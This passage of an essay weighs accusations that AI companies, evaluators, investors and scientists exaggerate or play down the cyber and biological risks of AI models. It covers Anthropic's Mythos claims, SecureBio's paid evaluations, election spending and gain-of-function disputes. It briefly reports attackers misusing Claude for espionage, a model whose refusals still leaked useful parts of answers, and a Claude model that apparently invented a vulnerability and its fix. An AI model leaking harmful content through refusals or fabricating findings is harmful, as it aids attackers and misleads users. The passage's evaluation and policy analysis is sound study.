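After the report, Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher AI regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". LeCun said Anthropic was "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence.

David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, had made a similar accusation a month before the espionage report. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that he was responding to a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic founder. Sacks blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* presented his remarks alongside LeCun's, but Sacks made his before the report existed.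 Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reported that he was still making the charge in August 2026, claiming that Anthropic wants rules so strict that only Anthropic can easily comply with them.

The strategy would work only if warnings led to a rule and that rule cost rivals more than it cost Anthropic. Murphy's reaction shows that the first condition is plausible, while the second depends on the rule. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) notes that Anthropic had called a proposed federal moratorium "too blunt" and later endorsed a major AI bill in California. That law, SB 53, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it is poorly suited to holding back start-ups.

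LeCun's version of the charge is harder to dismiss, because a rule that requires control after release would hurt developers of open-weight models more than a company like Anthropic, which runs its models on servers it controls. Once developers release an open-weight model, they can't take it back or monitor how people use it. But someone who sincerely feared that criminals would misuse powerful models would want that control too, so we can't tell from a company's support for the rule whether the company is acting from fear or strategy.

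The accusers also had interests at stake. LeCun's employer, Meta, had released the Llama family of open-weight models and stood to lose from restrictions on them, though he was reportedly preparing to leave. If he makes the same charge after leaving, Meta's interest can't be the whole explanation, but a new venture could give him another reason to make it. Axios pointed out that Sacks and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy technology interests in Silicon Valley. It asked whether this made Sacks's accusation hypocritical, and whether Anthropic was hypocritical to profess "appropriate fear" while raising and spending billions to advance AI.

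Another critic in the Fortune article complained that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was feeding public hostility to AI, which had contributed to opposition to data centres and was making business difficult for AI companies. This complaint is hard to reconcile with the claim that fear sells. Both could be true if Anthropic gained more from its reputation than it lost from the hostility, while its competitors shared the loss. Nobody in these exchanges offered figures for the gain or the loss.

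### Mythos and the 198 reviews

Anthropic gave its critics more to object to in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company said the model had found thousands of high-severity security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It withheld the model from general release and set up Project Glasswing, through which selected organisations could use Mythos to find and fix flaws in important software.

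Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that Anthropic's claim of "thousands" of vulnerabilities rested on just 198 manual reviews. In those reviews, expert contractors checked the model's vulnerability reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in about 90 percent of cases. Anthropic then extrapolated to the reports they hadn't checked.

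The small sample of 198 reports is less of a problem than the headline implies. If it were random, the margin of error would be about four percentage points, so the true rate of agreement would probably lie between 86 and 94 percent. How Anthropic picked the reports matters more, as does whether the contractors it was paying rated them as strictly as outsiders would have. Agreement about a flaw's severity also doesn't establish that an attacker could exploit it in practice.

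On that last point Tom's Hardware had better evidence, much of it from Anthropic's own documents. Anthropic conceded that a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg was not critical and would be hard to exploit. Mythos found several potential flaws in the Linux kernel but could not get past the system's other defences. In a test on more than 7,000 open-source stacks, it caused crashes in around 600 and found ten severe vulnerabilities. That was a large improvement on earlier Claude models, but a reader who had seen only the word "thousands" would have expected more.

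Anthropic had overreached on this subject before, in 2024, when its chief information security officer claimed in a post that a Claude model could find complex vulnerabilities with trivial prompting. According to The Stack, a researcher checked the officer's example and found that the model appeared to have invented both the flaw and the fix. The officer replied that the post was "written for a broad, non-expert audience".

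Anthropic had good reason to keep much of the evidence for Mythos secret at first. Over 99 percent of the vulnerabilities had not been patched when it made the announcement, according to *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), and publishing them would have helped attackers. Unlike many information hazards in biology, a software flaw becomes much safer to discuss once people have installed the fix. Outsiders can then check the claim, as they could with the 27-year-old flaw that Mythos found in the operating system OpenBSD.

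People also disagreed about why Anthropic was holding Mythos back. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wondered whether the company, which had recently suffered frequent outages, lacked the computing power for a general release. Richard Windsor, a mobile industry analyst, guessed that Mythos was an unfinished product that trusted partners were testing. Sincere caution would also have led Anthropic to limit access to a small group, so the restriction alone doesn't favour any of the three explanations.

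Security officers' reactions did not obviously follow their employers' interests. David Lindner of Contrast Security, a vendor, was unimpressed by the model because companies already have many known flaws that they never fix. Zach Lewis, who is responsible for security at a health sciences university and has nothing to sell, worried that it would let people with little coding experience break into systems. A cynic could attribute either opinion from a vendor to self-interest, since dismissing the model plays down a rival way of finding flaws and raising alarm could help sell security products.

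### How danger can advertise

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts inflated claims about a technology and so helps advertise it. Fierce Network's *Is Anthropic's Mythos a cybersecurity breakthrough, or just 'criti-hype'?* applied the idea to a company's warnings about its own product. A business that believes a technology is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe may conclude that it needs to use that technology itself.

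The argument relies on AI models being hard to judge from outside. People tend to believe a developer's warning about its model more readily than a boast, because the warning sounds like an admission. Customers who take the warning seriously then need a defence, which the same company can supply. Anthropic does follow this order in its espionage announcement. It describes what attackers did with Claude, says that the same abilities make Claude "crucial for cyber defense", and advises security teams to try using AI. But a company that honestly believed all three things would write the same announcement.

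Others helped spread the alarm over Mythos. Cisco, a Glasswing partner that sells network security, wrote of "the most consequential shift in the history of our industry". A *New York Times* headline called Anthropic's restraint "a terrifying warning sign". The newspaper doesn't sell AI models, and its headline is closer to what Vinsel had in mind than anything Anthropic wrote.

Jones (2025), in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing*, argued that the company's disclosures had strengthened its reputation for openness. She thought the spies' choice of Claude over Chinese models such as DeepSeek also made Anthropic look like the leader. But she cited research in which scandals made consumers less likely to buy from a company, and other work suggesting that repeated or vague disclosures can provoke scepticism. The second finding fits the reception of the espionage report,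 whose vagueness annoyed practitioners.

People suspected AI developers of selling fear before Anthropic existed. In 2019 OpenAI held back GPT-2 as too dangerous, then later released it without disaster. Windsor thought such episodes had probably helped the company raise money. He predicted that just before Anthropic next needed funds, it would declare Mythos safe and release it to anyone who wanted it.

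Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Two weeks later it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Fable has strong safeguards and is generally available, but organisations must apply for Mythos. Windsor had predicted that Anthropic would sell the capability widely and drop the restrictions, but only the first happened. We can infer little from the timing, because a company that often raises money will release most of its products near a fundraising.

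### What the warnings have cost

Amodei (2025) replied to the accusations a week after Sacks's post, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He wrote that AI should be "a force for human progress, not peril", and that this meant speaking honestly about risks and benefits. An insincere chief executive could have written the same words, so actions that disadvantage the company should be better evidence of sincerity. Anthropic's supporters can point to several.

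Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The donations are a straightforward cost. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, because it pays for the computing rather than the list price. Free trials are also a normal way to win customers. Anthropic also gave up some sales by limiting access, but how many depends on whether it had the computing power to serve more users.

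The largest visible setback came from the government. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic withdrew Mythos and Fable 5 after the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered it to cut off access for foreign nationals. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reports that the company disabled commercial access within hours, although some American partners in Glasswing kept access. Both models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

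The order is evidence that warnings can hurt the company that gives them, but only weak evidence about why Anthropic gave them. If Anthropic had been using fear to bring regulation down on its rivals, the plan failed, because the order fell on Anthropic. The order also came from the administration whose own adviser had dismissed the company's warnings as fear-mongering. But Anthropic did not choose to be subject to the order, and there is no sign that it expected to be. A company can talk up a danger for commercial reasons without expecting officials to believe it and act against the company.

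The training delay was voluntary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. Developers are racing to release the strongest model, so the delay could hurt Anthropic commercially.

The delay is evidence of sincere worry only to the extent that a purely commercial company would have been less likely to delay. Suppose a sincerely worried company would have a 60 percent chance of delaying and a purely commercial one a 30 percent chance. An observer who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should then put the probability of sincerity at about 67 percent. If the delay was also good for business, the chance for a purely commercial company might be 50 percent, and the observer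 should move only to about 55 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a delay that also benefits the company is poor evidence of sincerity.

This delay might benefit Anthropic financially. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay, and the computing power set aside for training could be used to serve customers. Anthropic announced the delay five weeks after filing to go public, when a reputation for caution might reassure wary investors and corporate buyers. Other investors might have thought the company was falling behind. Without knowing how Anthropic expected the delay to affect its revenue or share price, an outsider can't say which effect was larger.

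Even a ruinous sacrifice would be evidence mainly against deliberate exaggeration, not against motivated reasoning or selection. Amodei was still at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2 in 2019, so he had encountered such warnings at work well before Anthropic had a valuation to protect. Outside evaluators have since tested the models' abilities, and their results are a better check on whether the warnings were accurate.

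## The charge that companies with models to sell play the risk down

Although Anthropic's critics say that fear sells, a developer that expects a warning to bring regulation or delay a release has a commercial reason to reassure people. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, accused people in the industry of playing down the risk before chatbots were in wide use. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), he wrote that people whose careers, funding and stock options depend on unobstructed AI development find it very hard to accept that their product may be unsafe. He compared them to tobacco companies that had called cigarettes safe and oil companies that dismissed concerns about the climate despite knowing better.

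Yampolskiy was mostly discussing superintelligent machines, not help for attackers. He called the sceptics smart and ethical, which suggests motivated reasoning, but the oil companies in his comparison were lying. He also appealed to a broad consensus in the AI safety community, which is partly a selection effect. His point about incentives doesn't depend on that consensus, and it applies especially to companies that release open-weight models.

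### Marginal risk and open-weight models

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. If it is high, a company that runs its model on its own servers can add filters, watch for misuse or restrict access, and keep selling. An open-weight developer loses most of those options at release. A finding of high marginal risk might therefore prevent it from releasing the model at all, so it has more to gain from a low estimate.

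Investors have a similar interest. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI. Casado argued in 2024 that governments should depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI" relative to existing computer systems. This rule puts the burden of proof on people who want new regulation, and delaying it suits his firm, though someone with no investments could hold the same view.

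How much risk a new model adds depends on which tools count as already existing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of ten successive open-weight models raises a novice's chance of completing a harmful task by one percentage point. The tenth model's developer can truthfully say that it adds only one point over the ninth. Compared with the internet before chatbots, the ten models together have added ten points. Both figures are correct, but developers have an obvious reason to prefer the smaller one.

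### The argument of *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*

The best-known scholarly case for reassurance came partly from employees of companies that sell models. In it, Peppin and colleagues examined two ways AI might increase biological risk. A chatbot could help someone find information and plan an attack, or specialised software trained on biological data could help someone design a more harmful agent.

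They tabulated four studies of chatbots. The student exercise that 1a3orn criticised had no internet-only group. A RAND study with 45 participants and an OpenAI study with 100 each had one, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from AI. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3, but did not give the number of participants or make clear whether the result was statistically significant.

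Peppin and colleagues then argued that planning is only an early step in an attack, and they knew of no experiment linking better information to success at the later steps. They thought the specialised software was unreliable outside simulations, had too little training data and was hard to use without expertise, so the danger was mainly limited to states and other sophisticated users. They concluded that biological harm from AI was a future risk rather than an immediate threat, but that dismissing it would be irresponsible.

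That was a reasonable summary of the published experiments in 2024, but the authors relied too much on the lack of statistical significance. If AI doubled the share of people who complete a task from 10 to 20 percent, a trial with 50 people in each group would miss the improvement about seven times in ten. The authors also wrote in a table caption that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase, although the table lists the significance as unclear for Anthropic. This small error makes the evidence look more reassuring than it was.

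Cohere and Mistral AI, which employed four of the 13 authors, have both released open-weight models. The first and last authors, also the paper's contacts, worked at Cohere's research arm. One recommendation, that researchers concentrate on models built for biology "rather than all general purpose AI models", suits both companies particularly well because they sell general-purpose models. The authors gave a scientific reason for the advice, and the academics among them endorsed it too. The paper lists the company jobs on its first page, while some other papers leave such ties unlisted.

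The charge is hard to apply to one of those academics, Stephen Casper of MIT. He helped write this review, and by February 2025 he was the lead author of *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which accuses industry of using calls for evidence to delay regulation. Casper could, without contradiction, accept that the evidence for uplift was weak and still think that governments should make companies produce more evidence.

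### The comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels

Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, make the tobacco comparison in the most detail. In 1954, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, tobacco companies ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to work with those who protected public health. They also created a council to fund independent scientists. By 1986 it claimed to have spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The people who controlled the grants, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. Much of the research was good, but the council kept out the questions that most threatened the industry.

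For the modern half of the comparison, Abdalla and Abdalla looked up the computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 (52 percent) had received grants or awards from large technology companies. They couldn't establish the funding of another 118, so the share among all 267 could be from 29 to 73 percent. When they also counted past jobs and support during graduate study, the share of professors with known ties rose to 84 percent.

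Of the professors who had published on AI ethics, 58 percent had received direct funding and 97 percent had some financial tie, though the second figure comes from only 33 people. The 58 percent matches the figure for AI professors in general, so the data show no sign that companies had singled out the ethicists.

Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that technology companies set out to influence academics. Lawsuits forced the tobacco industry to hand over documents that revealed its intentions, and nobody has obtained comparable documents from technology companies. They also concede that the four universities they studied are not typical, that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that they chose tobacco partly for the gut reaction it provokes. Their ethics data stop in April 2020 and do not cover uplift. The study establishes that companies had the opportunity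 to influence academics, but it does not measure whether the money changed anyone's conclusions.

Google has itself made the same kind of argument. It questioned research by a group that had criticized it because the group took money from Oracle, which had an incentive to hurt Google.

Casper and colleagues extended the comparison to fossil fuels and to arguments over AI regulation. They printed three calls for more evidence and asked readers to guess which concerned AI. One came from a cancer doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, another from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the third from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a Californian AI bill. The three passages are hard to tell apart. But people also ask for more evidence when they need it, and we can't tell from the wording whether they do. Tobacco companies privately accepted the findings they disputed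 in public, whereas neither paper presents documents showing an AI developer doing the same about uplift.

Casper and colleagues' argument about two kinds of regulation is better than the resemblance between quotations. They distinguish limits on what developers may do with their systems from procedural rules, such as requirements to register models, report incidents and let outsiders assess the risks. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone the limits, but it is a poor reason to postpone registration or incident reporting, because those rules would supply the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues consider most procedural rules a light burden, though a small developer might disagree.

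This suggests a way to test people who call for more evidence. Those who want to know the answer should usually support rules that would help to find it, even if they oppose a ban, while those using uncertainty to delay regulation should object to both.

### Five company roles

Casper and colleagues' main example of an undisclosed interest is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by 17 researchers. It argued that policymakers should demand strong evidence of a risk before making commitments that are hard to reverse. Five of the 17, Fei-Fei Li, Joelle Pineau, Gaël Varoquaux, Ion Stoica and Percy Liang, had company roles that the article did not list. These roles included vice president of AI research at Meta and co-founder of World Labs, Together.ai, Databricks, Anyscale and :probabl. Future regulation might affect any of these companies.

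In October 2024, before Casper and colleagues published their criticism, the authors added a note to the article saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations and that it gave their personal views. Casper and colleagues replied that the note still didn't name the companies. Many researchers would probably have recognised the authors' names anyway, but a legislator might not have, and the article was meant for policymakers. Naming the companies would have taken one more sentence, though disclosure can sometimes make readers more trusting instead of more careful.

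The accusation of bias is weaker than the accusation of poor disclosure. Twelve other people signed the same text, and Casper and colleagues don't accuse them of hiding anything. They report that the article also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, and asked policymakers to look into transparency requirements. These proposals would produce evidence, so the article partly passes the test above. Casper and colleagues object that it gave regulators no specific role in most of them, and a registry that companies can ignore would produce little evidence.

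The two camps are closer than the word "conflict" implies. Rishi Bommasani, the article's first author, also co-wrote *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, and Casper and colleagues thank him for discussions.

### Who pays the evaluators

Outside testing could settle some of these arguments, but developers often pay for it. SecureBio's position is especially awkward. 1a3orn accused its researchers of producing alarming work with money from Open Philanthropy, and the nonprofit has more recently taken a much larger sum from the developer side.

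In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation gave $17.2 million to SecureBio's Detection division, which looks for outbreaks by sequencing genetic material from wastewater and nasal swabs. SecureBio also has a separate AI division that tests models, including OpenAI's. The foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI's for-profit company, and the two have almost identical boards. When the idea of working with OpenAI first came up, some SecureBio staff said the company could start by not making models that help people create pandemics.

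A SecureBio employee who helped arrange the grant discussed the conflict openly when SecureBio announced the funding. The employee pointed out that payment for testing is a closer tie than the grant. OpenAI covered SecureBio's costs for assessing GPT-5.5, and there is no separate division between the evaluators and that money.

When SecureBio assessed GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the leaders of the AI division knew that the foundation had been giving encouraging signs for months but had not yet decided on the grant. SecureBio nevertheless reported that a pre-release version had outscored every human expert who had taken its virology test. It also found that some of the model's refusals still contained useful parts of the answer, and concluded that the potential to help experts with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration". The report did describe refusals in conversation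 as relatively robust.

The employee considered this the strongest evidence of SecureBio's independence. It is good evidence that nobody used the grant to suppress criticism. A developer that wants its model to look capable might not mind high scores, but the criticism of the refusals was unwelcome news about a product close to release. It is harder to tell from one report whether SecureBio would have been harsher without OpenAI's money.

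The employee's main worry about independence was that evaluators would gradually become more generous without anyone at OpenAI asking them to. SecureBio also evaluates Anthropic's models and has received money from Anthropic employees, so the same worry applies to Anthropic. Evaluators might also be unfairly harsh to prove their independence. The employee asked readers to point out errors of either kind and promised to resign if necessary to stop anyone using the grant as leverage over the AI team.

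SecureBio has written rules against the cruder forms of influence. It accepts no payment that depends on its results, gives developers no control over its research and discloses in its public reports whether a developer paid. Developers see a report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable findings. When results are safe to publish, SecureBio releases its own report alongside the company's. SecureBio says its AI and Detection divisions have separate leaders, budgets and deliverables.

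For a later model, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model, while SecureBio chose the methods. Such advice should make a model look more dangerous.

These rules should work well against deliberate interference and the suppression of results. They protect less against drift, because an evaluator can follow all of them and still describe an ambiguous result a little more kindly. A better check would be to have evaluators with different funders assess the same model without seeing each other's reports. If SecureBio were consistently gentler with the companies that pay it, comparing the reports would eventually show that.

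Other evaluators have different rules about company money. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) asks developers to pay a market rate for testing, but rules out other grants or investments from organisations that Apollo evaluates. A gift like the one to SecureBio would probably break that rule, unless Apollo treated the OpenAI Foundation and the OpenAI company as separate organisations. METR refuses company money, so it depends on donors who may have their own opinions about the risk. Evaluators can also take public money. SecureBio has won a contract from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and belongs to a consortium that will develop tests for the European Commission over three years.

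The employee's main concern about the grant was that OpenAI might point to the foundation's gift as proof that it was dealing with the danger, and so face less pressure to improve its safeguards. This concern had little to do with evaluation reports, since the company could reassure the public without disputing any finding about uplift.

### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and investors also spent heavily on the November 2026 US midterm elections, mostly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker's total of $79 million in AI super PAC spending on 68 House and Senate seats. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) gives a larger figure of more than $180 million, but it counts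 donations that companies and their leading figures had made by September, to nonprofits as well as super PACs. Both totals include money from opponents and supporters of stricter regulation.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Named donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of Andreessen Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic, $40 million to an associated nonprofit; Dario Amodei, $1 million |
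| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Anthropic's $40 million went to Public First Action in two gifts, in February and July 2026 (Reuters, *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group*, 2026). Amodei separately gave his $1 million to a super PAC (Baeza Garcia, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, 2026). Anthropic did not allow its money to be spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The restriction may matter less than it seems, because a group with $40 million for its other work can save more of its remaining donations for campaigns.

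Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote a state AI safety law, attracted the most money. He lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same law. Supporters of regulation outspent their opponents in that race. By Stan's figures, Public First alone spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future, although Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* gave a lower estimate of roughly $12 million. In the general election, Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who also lost.

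These sums indicate how much regulation matters to the donors, but they don't show that anyone paid an expert to change an estimate of uplift. Donations and risk claims can be only loosely connected. OpenAI warned in April 2025 that its models might soon help bioterrorists, and a few months later its president was funding a campaign for light regulation. Politico reports that OpenAI later distanced itself from Leading the Future and began to support mandatory federal reviews of the most advanced models.

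Election money could still affect the debate indirectly, if politicians decided that taking an interest in AI risk would expose them to hostile advertising. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which favours regulation, thought Leading the Future had looked capable of scaring politicians in this way before the Bores race but seemed much less frightening after it. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology industry group, dismissed such talk as spin from the losing side. But someone familiar with Leading the Future's strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to mount another attack on that scale.

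## The charge that scientists and security professionals play the risk down to protect their field

Most virologists have no AI model to sell, and neither do most penetration testers, whom organisations pay to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. Anyone who suspects these experts of playing down uplift has to point to other interests. One is the freedom to do research without new restrictions. Another is the value of skills that took years to learn and would be worth less if a chatbot could supply them. Scientists have faced the accusation about research freedom for more than a decade, in a dispute that began well before chatbots. The accusation about skills has much less support.

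### Judging one's own experiments

Critics use "gain-of-function research" to mean experiments that may make a pathogen more dangerous, but virologists also use it for the many harmless experiments that give an organism a new trait. The dispute began in 2011, after two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) altered a deadly bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets. Government advisers first recommended publishing the results with some details removed, then voted to publish both papers. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* reports that two senior NIH officials, including Anthony Fauci, whose office had paid for the research, argued for publication at the deciding meeting.

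In 2014 the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and a coauthor used records of laboratory infections to argue that such experiments could start a pandemic. Such a calculation multiplies the chance that a worker catches the virus by the chance that it then spreads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory has one infection per 500 years of work and that one infection in ten starts an outbreak. A dozen laboratories working for ten years would then have about a 2.4 percent chance of starting one. If infections were ten times rarer, the chance would be about 0.24 percent. Prominent virologists said Lipsitch had misinterpreted the infection data and overstated the risk. With so little data, someone who wants the research to continue can sincerely find the lower figure more plausible.

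Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory did one of the bird flu experiments, rejected the attempt to estimate the risk in numbers at a workshop in 2015. "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense," he said, according to The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*. A bad estimate can be worse than none, but without a better one, the decision depends on the judgement of experts, many of whom want to do the experiments.

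Lipsitch helped organise a group that called for a formal assessment of risks and benefits, and hundreds of scientists signed its statement. The Columbia virologist Vincent Racaniello planned a rival statement for people who "don't agree with the fact that we need a risk-benefit". It expressed confidence in existing safety standards and also got hundreds of signatures. The US government paused funding for some of the experiments later that year and lifted the pause in 2017 after setting up a special review.

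COVID-19 made the accusations harsher. Laura Kahn, a former Princeton research scholar, told Undark that virologists should have asked themselves, "Could we have been responsible for this?" Bryce Nickels, a molecular biologist at Rutgers who co-founded the campaign group Biosafety Now, blamed a group of insiders for trying to "make policies where the goal is to not hinder research". The philosophers Heather Douglas and T. Y. Branch charge more generally that scientists invoke their autonomy to escape responsibility for consequences they could foresee. The New Atlantis cites an earlier case, the American Chemical Society's lobbying against a ban on chemical weapons after the First World War.

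### The virologists' reply

In January 2023, more than 150 virologists, including Goodrum and Lowen, answered their critics in *Virology under the Microscope*. They accepted that some experiments carry more risk than benefit and that there must be a way to prevent them. But they argued that safety committees, funding agencies and journals already provide layers of review, with stricter checks for the few experiments that could make a pandemic more likely. Redundant or cumbersome rules, they said, would delay vaccines and treatments. They wrote that decisions about further restrictions "should not be legislated" and wanted scientists with the relevant expertise to make them, with oversight from Congress.

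The authors disclosed their interests thoroughly. Most listed NIH funding, and many had ties to companies that make drugs or vaccines. Four were editors in chief of the three journals that published the commentary.

Their choice of examples is more revealing than their funding. They listed 22 useful gain-of-function experiments, including bacteria that make insulin and viruses that carry an electrical current. Only two, on bird flu and a bat coronavirus, are clearly the kind critics most wanted to restrict. The list shows why a badly drafted rule could do damage, but it makes the disputed experiments look more useful than they may be. It also includes a virus engineered to make mice infertile. The New Atlantis points out that researchers working on a mouse contraceptive in the early 2000s accidentally made a mouse virus more lethal.

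Oversight also had gaps, despite the claim that it was already stringent. By January 2023, officials had judged just three lines of research risky enough for the special review, according to Greenfieldboyce (2023), in *Virologists defend their science as officials eye more oversight of risky experiments*. They did not apply it to coronavirus studies led by the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance, which passed some of its NIH money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Nobody has established where COVID-19 came from, but a review meant for the riskiest research should at least have examined those studies.

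There is better evidence that oversight can hold up useful work. In 2017, Seema Lakdawala, then a virologist at the University of Pittsburgh, received a shipment of weakened bird flu viruses. Safety officers thought the viruses were on a list of restricted agents and had the police confiscate them. Lakdawala says the university eventually acknowledged that they weren't dangerous, while the university says it followed all appropriate procedures. Another team applied for NIH money in February 2022 to study mutations that had already appeared in the COVID-19 virus. Reviewers rejected the project in July 2024, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful. These accounts come from people with an interest in lighter rules, but a two-year delay is still harmful.

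Virologists' private comments suggest that they weren't lying in public. Some told The New Atlantis that they believed the safety rules were robust, at least in high-security American laboratories. They worried more about careers, since journals may prefer experiments on real viruses to safer alternatives, and riskier work is easier to publish. Goodrum and colleagues seem to have believed what they wrote in their commentary but left out this concern, which is closer to selective omission than to deliberate exaggeration.

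The profession also did not resist every new rule. The American Society for Microbiology, whose journals carried the commentary, urged the government that same month to adopt draft recommendations for wider review. It later opposed a Senate bill to give an independent board power over funding. A purely self-interested society might have opposed both, but it might also have accepted a rule it could help shape in the hope of avoiding a harsher one. The critics had ambitions too. Nickels, who advised on the Senate bill and regarded it as a de facto ban, offered names for the new board.

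Scientists who do the experiments know best what can go wrong in the lab. They don't learn from that work how fast an escaped virus would spread through a city, which is a question for epidemiologists, or how much risk everyone else should have to accept. Similarly, when a virologist assesses uplift, their experience is good evidence about the obstacles but much weaker evidence about how much a new AI model would help a stranger overcome them.

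### Protein designers and their commitments

Scientists who build AI tools for biology have a similar interest in avoiding restrictions. Some of these tools design proteins, the molecules that carry out most functions in living cells. Governments worried about misuse could limit the data that developers train on or stop them from sharing the finished models. In October 2023 protein designers met at the University of Washington to discuss safety, and in March 2024 they published ten voluntary commitments as *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI*. By April 2025 the commitments had 186 signatories.

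The signatories promised to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. They also promised to test their own software and limit its release if they found serious risks they couldn't resolve. These promises are useful, but each signatory decides how to carry them out. The signatories also declared that the benefits of current tools "far outweigh" the potential for harm. They said risks should "never be overstated or used as an unjustified excuse to limit open science", but included no equivalent warning against understating risks.

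The safeguard that protein designers prefer would leave them free to publish their models while suppliers did most of the checking. Baker and Church (2024), in *Protein design meets biosecurity*, called for makers of synthetic DNA to screen and record what they produce, and objected to scientists using biosecurity as an excuse not to share methods. David Baker directs the institute that hosted the 2023 meeting. Yann LeCun, who supported the commitments, wanted governments to control the machines that make proteins, "not the AI research itself", according to DailyAI.

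There is a sound scientific reason for it, however. A protein that exists only on a computer can't hurt anyone, so every attacker who uses such a design has to get it made. An executive at Twist Bioscience, which sells synthetic DNA, also supported the commitments, although Twist already screens orders and may welcome a rule that binds its competitors. Other supporters disagreed with each other about the influence of philanthropic money. They included Nancy Connell, who had complained of pressure to please Open Philanthropy, and Tom Inglesby, the director of the Johns Hopkins centre she complained about.

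The designers set out their objections in more detail when the US government asked for advice. Curtis, Johnson and colleagues (2024) wrote *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations* on behalf of people associated with Rosetta Commons, a consortium of more than 100 laboratories that develop protein software. They surveyed the community and received about 54 responses, mostly at one European conference. Respondents were divided over whether safety can justify limiting access to a tool, but most did not find the justifications offered so far credible. Some suspected Google DeepMind of withholding models for commercial reasons. These respondents were themselves making an accusation about incentives, against a company that had been more cautious than they wanted.

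Most respondents were confident they could assess the safety of their own research. Yet Curtis and colleagues found no common method for assessing biological AI models, and knew of no developer who had decided in advance what result would require a safeguard. Both findings can be true, because many respondents were probably users of the tools rather than developers. Still, scientists who feel able to judge a risk without an agreed way to measure it are in much the same position as the virologists in 2014.

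Curtis and colleagues wanted the missing evidence collected, and they asked for better tests, public funding for those tests and assessments that start before anyone trains a model. They also wanted developers to commit to an evaluation plan in advance, which would make an inconvenient result harder to dismiss. These proposals count in their favour, although they wanted any restrictions to wait for evidence that could take years to collect.

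### From screening DNA to limiting data

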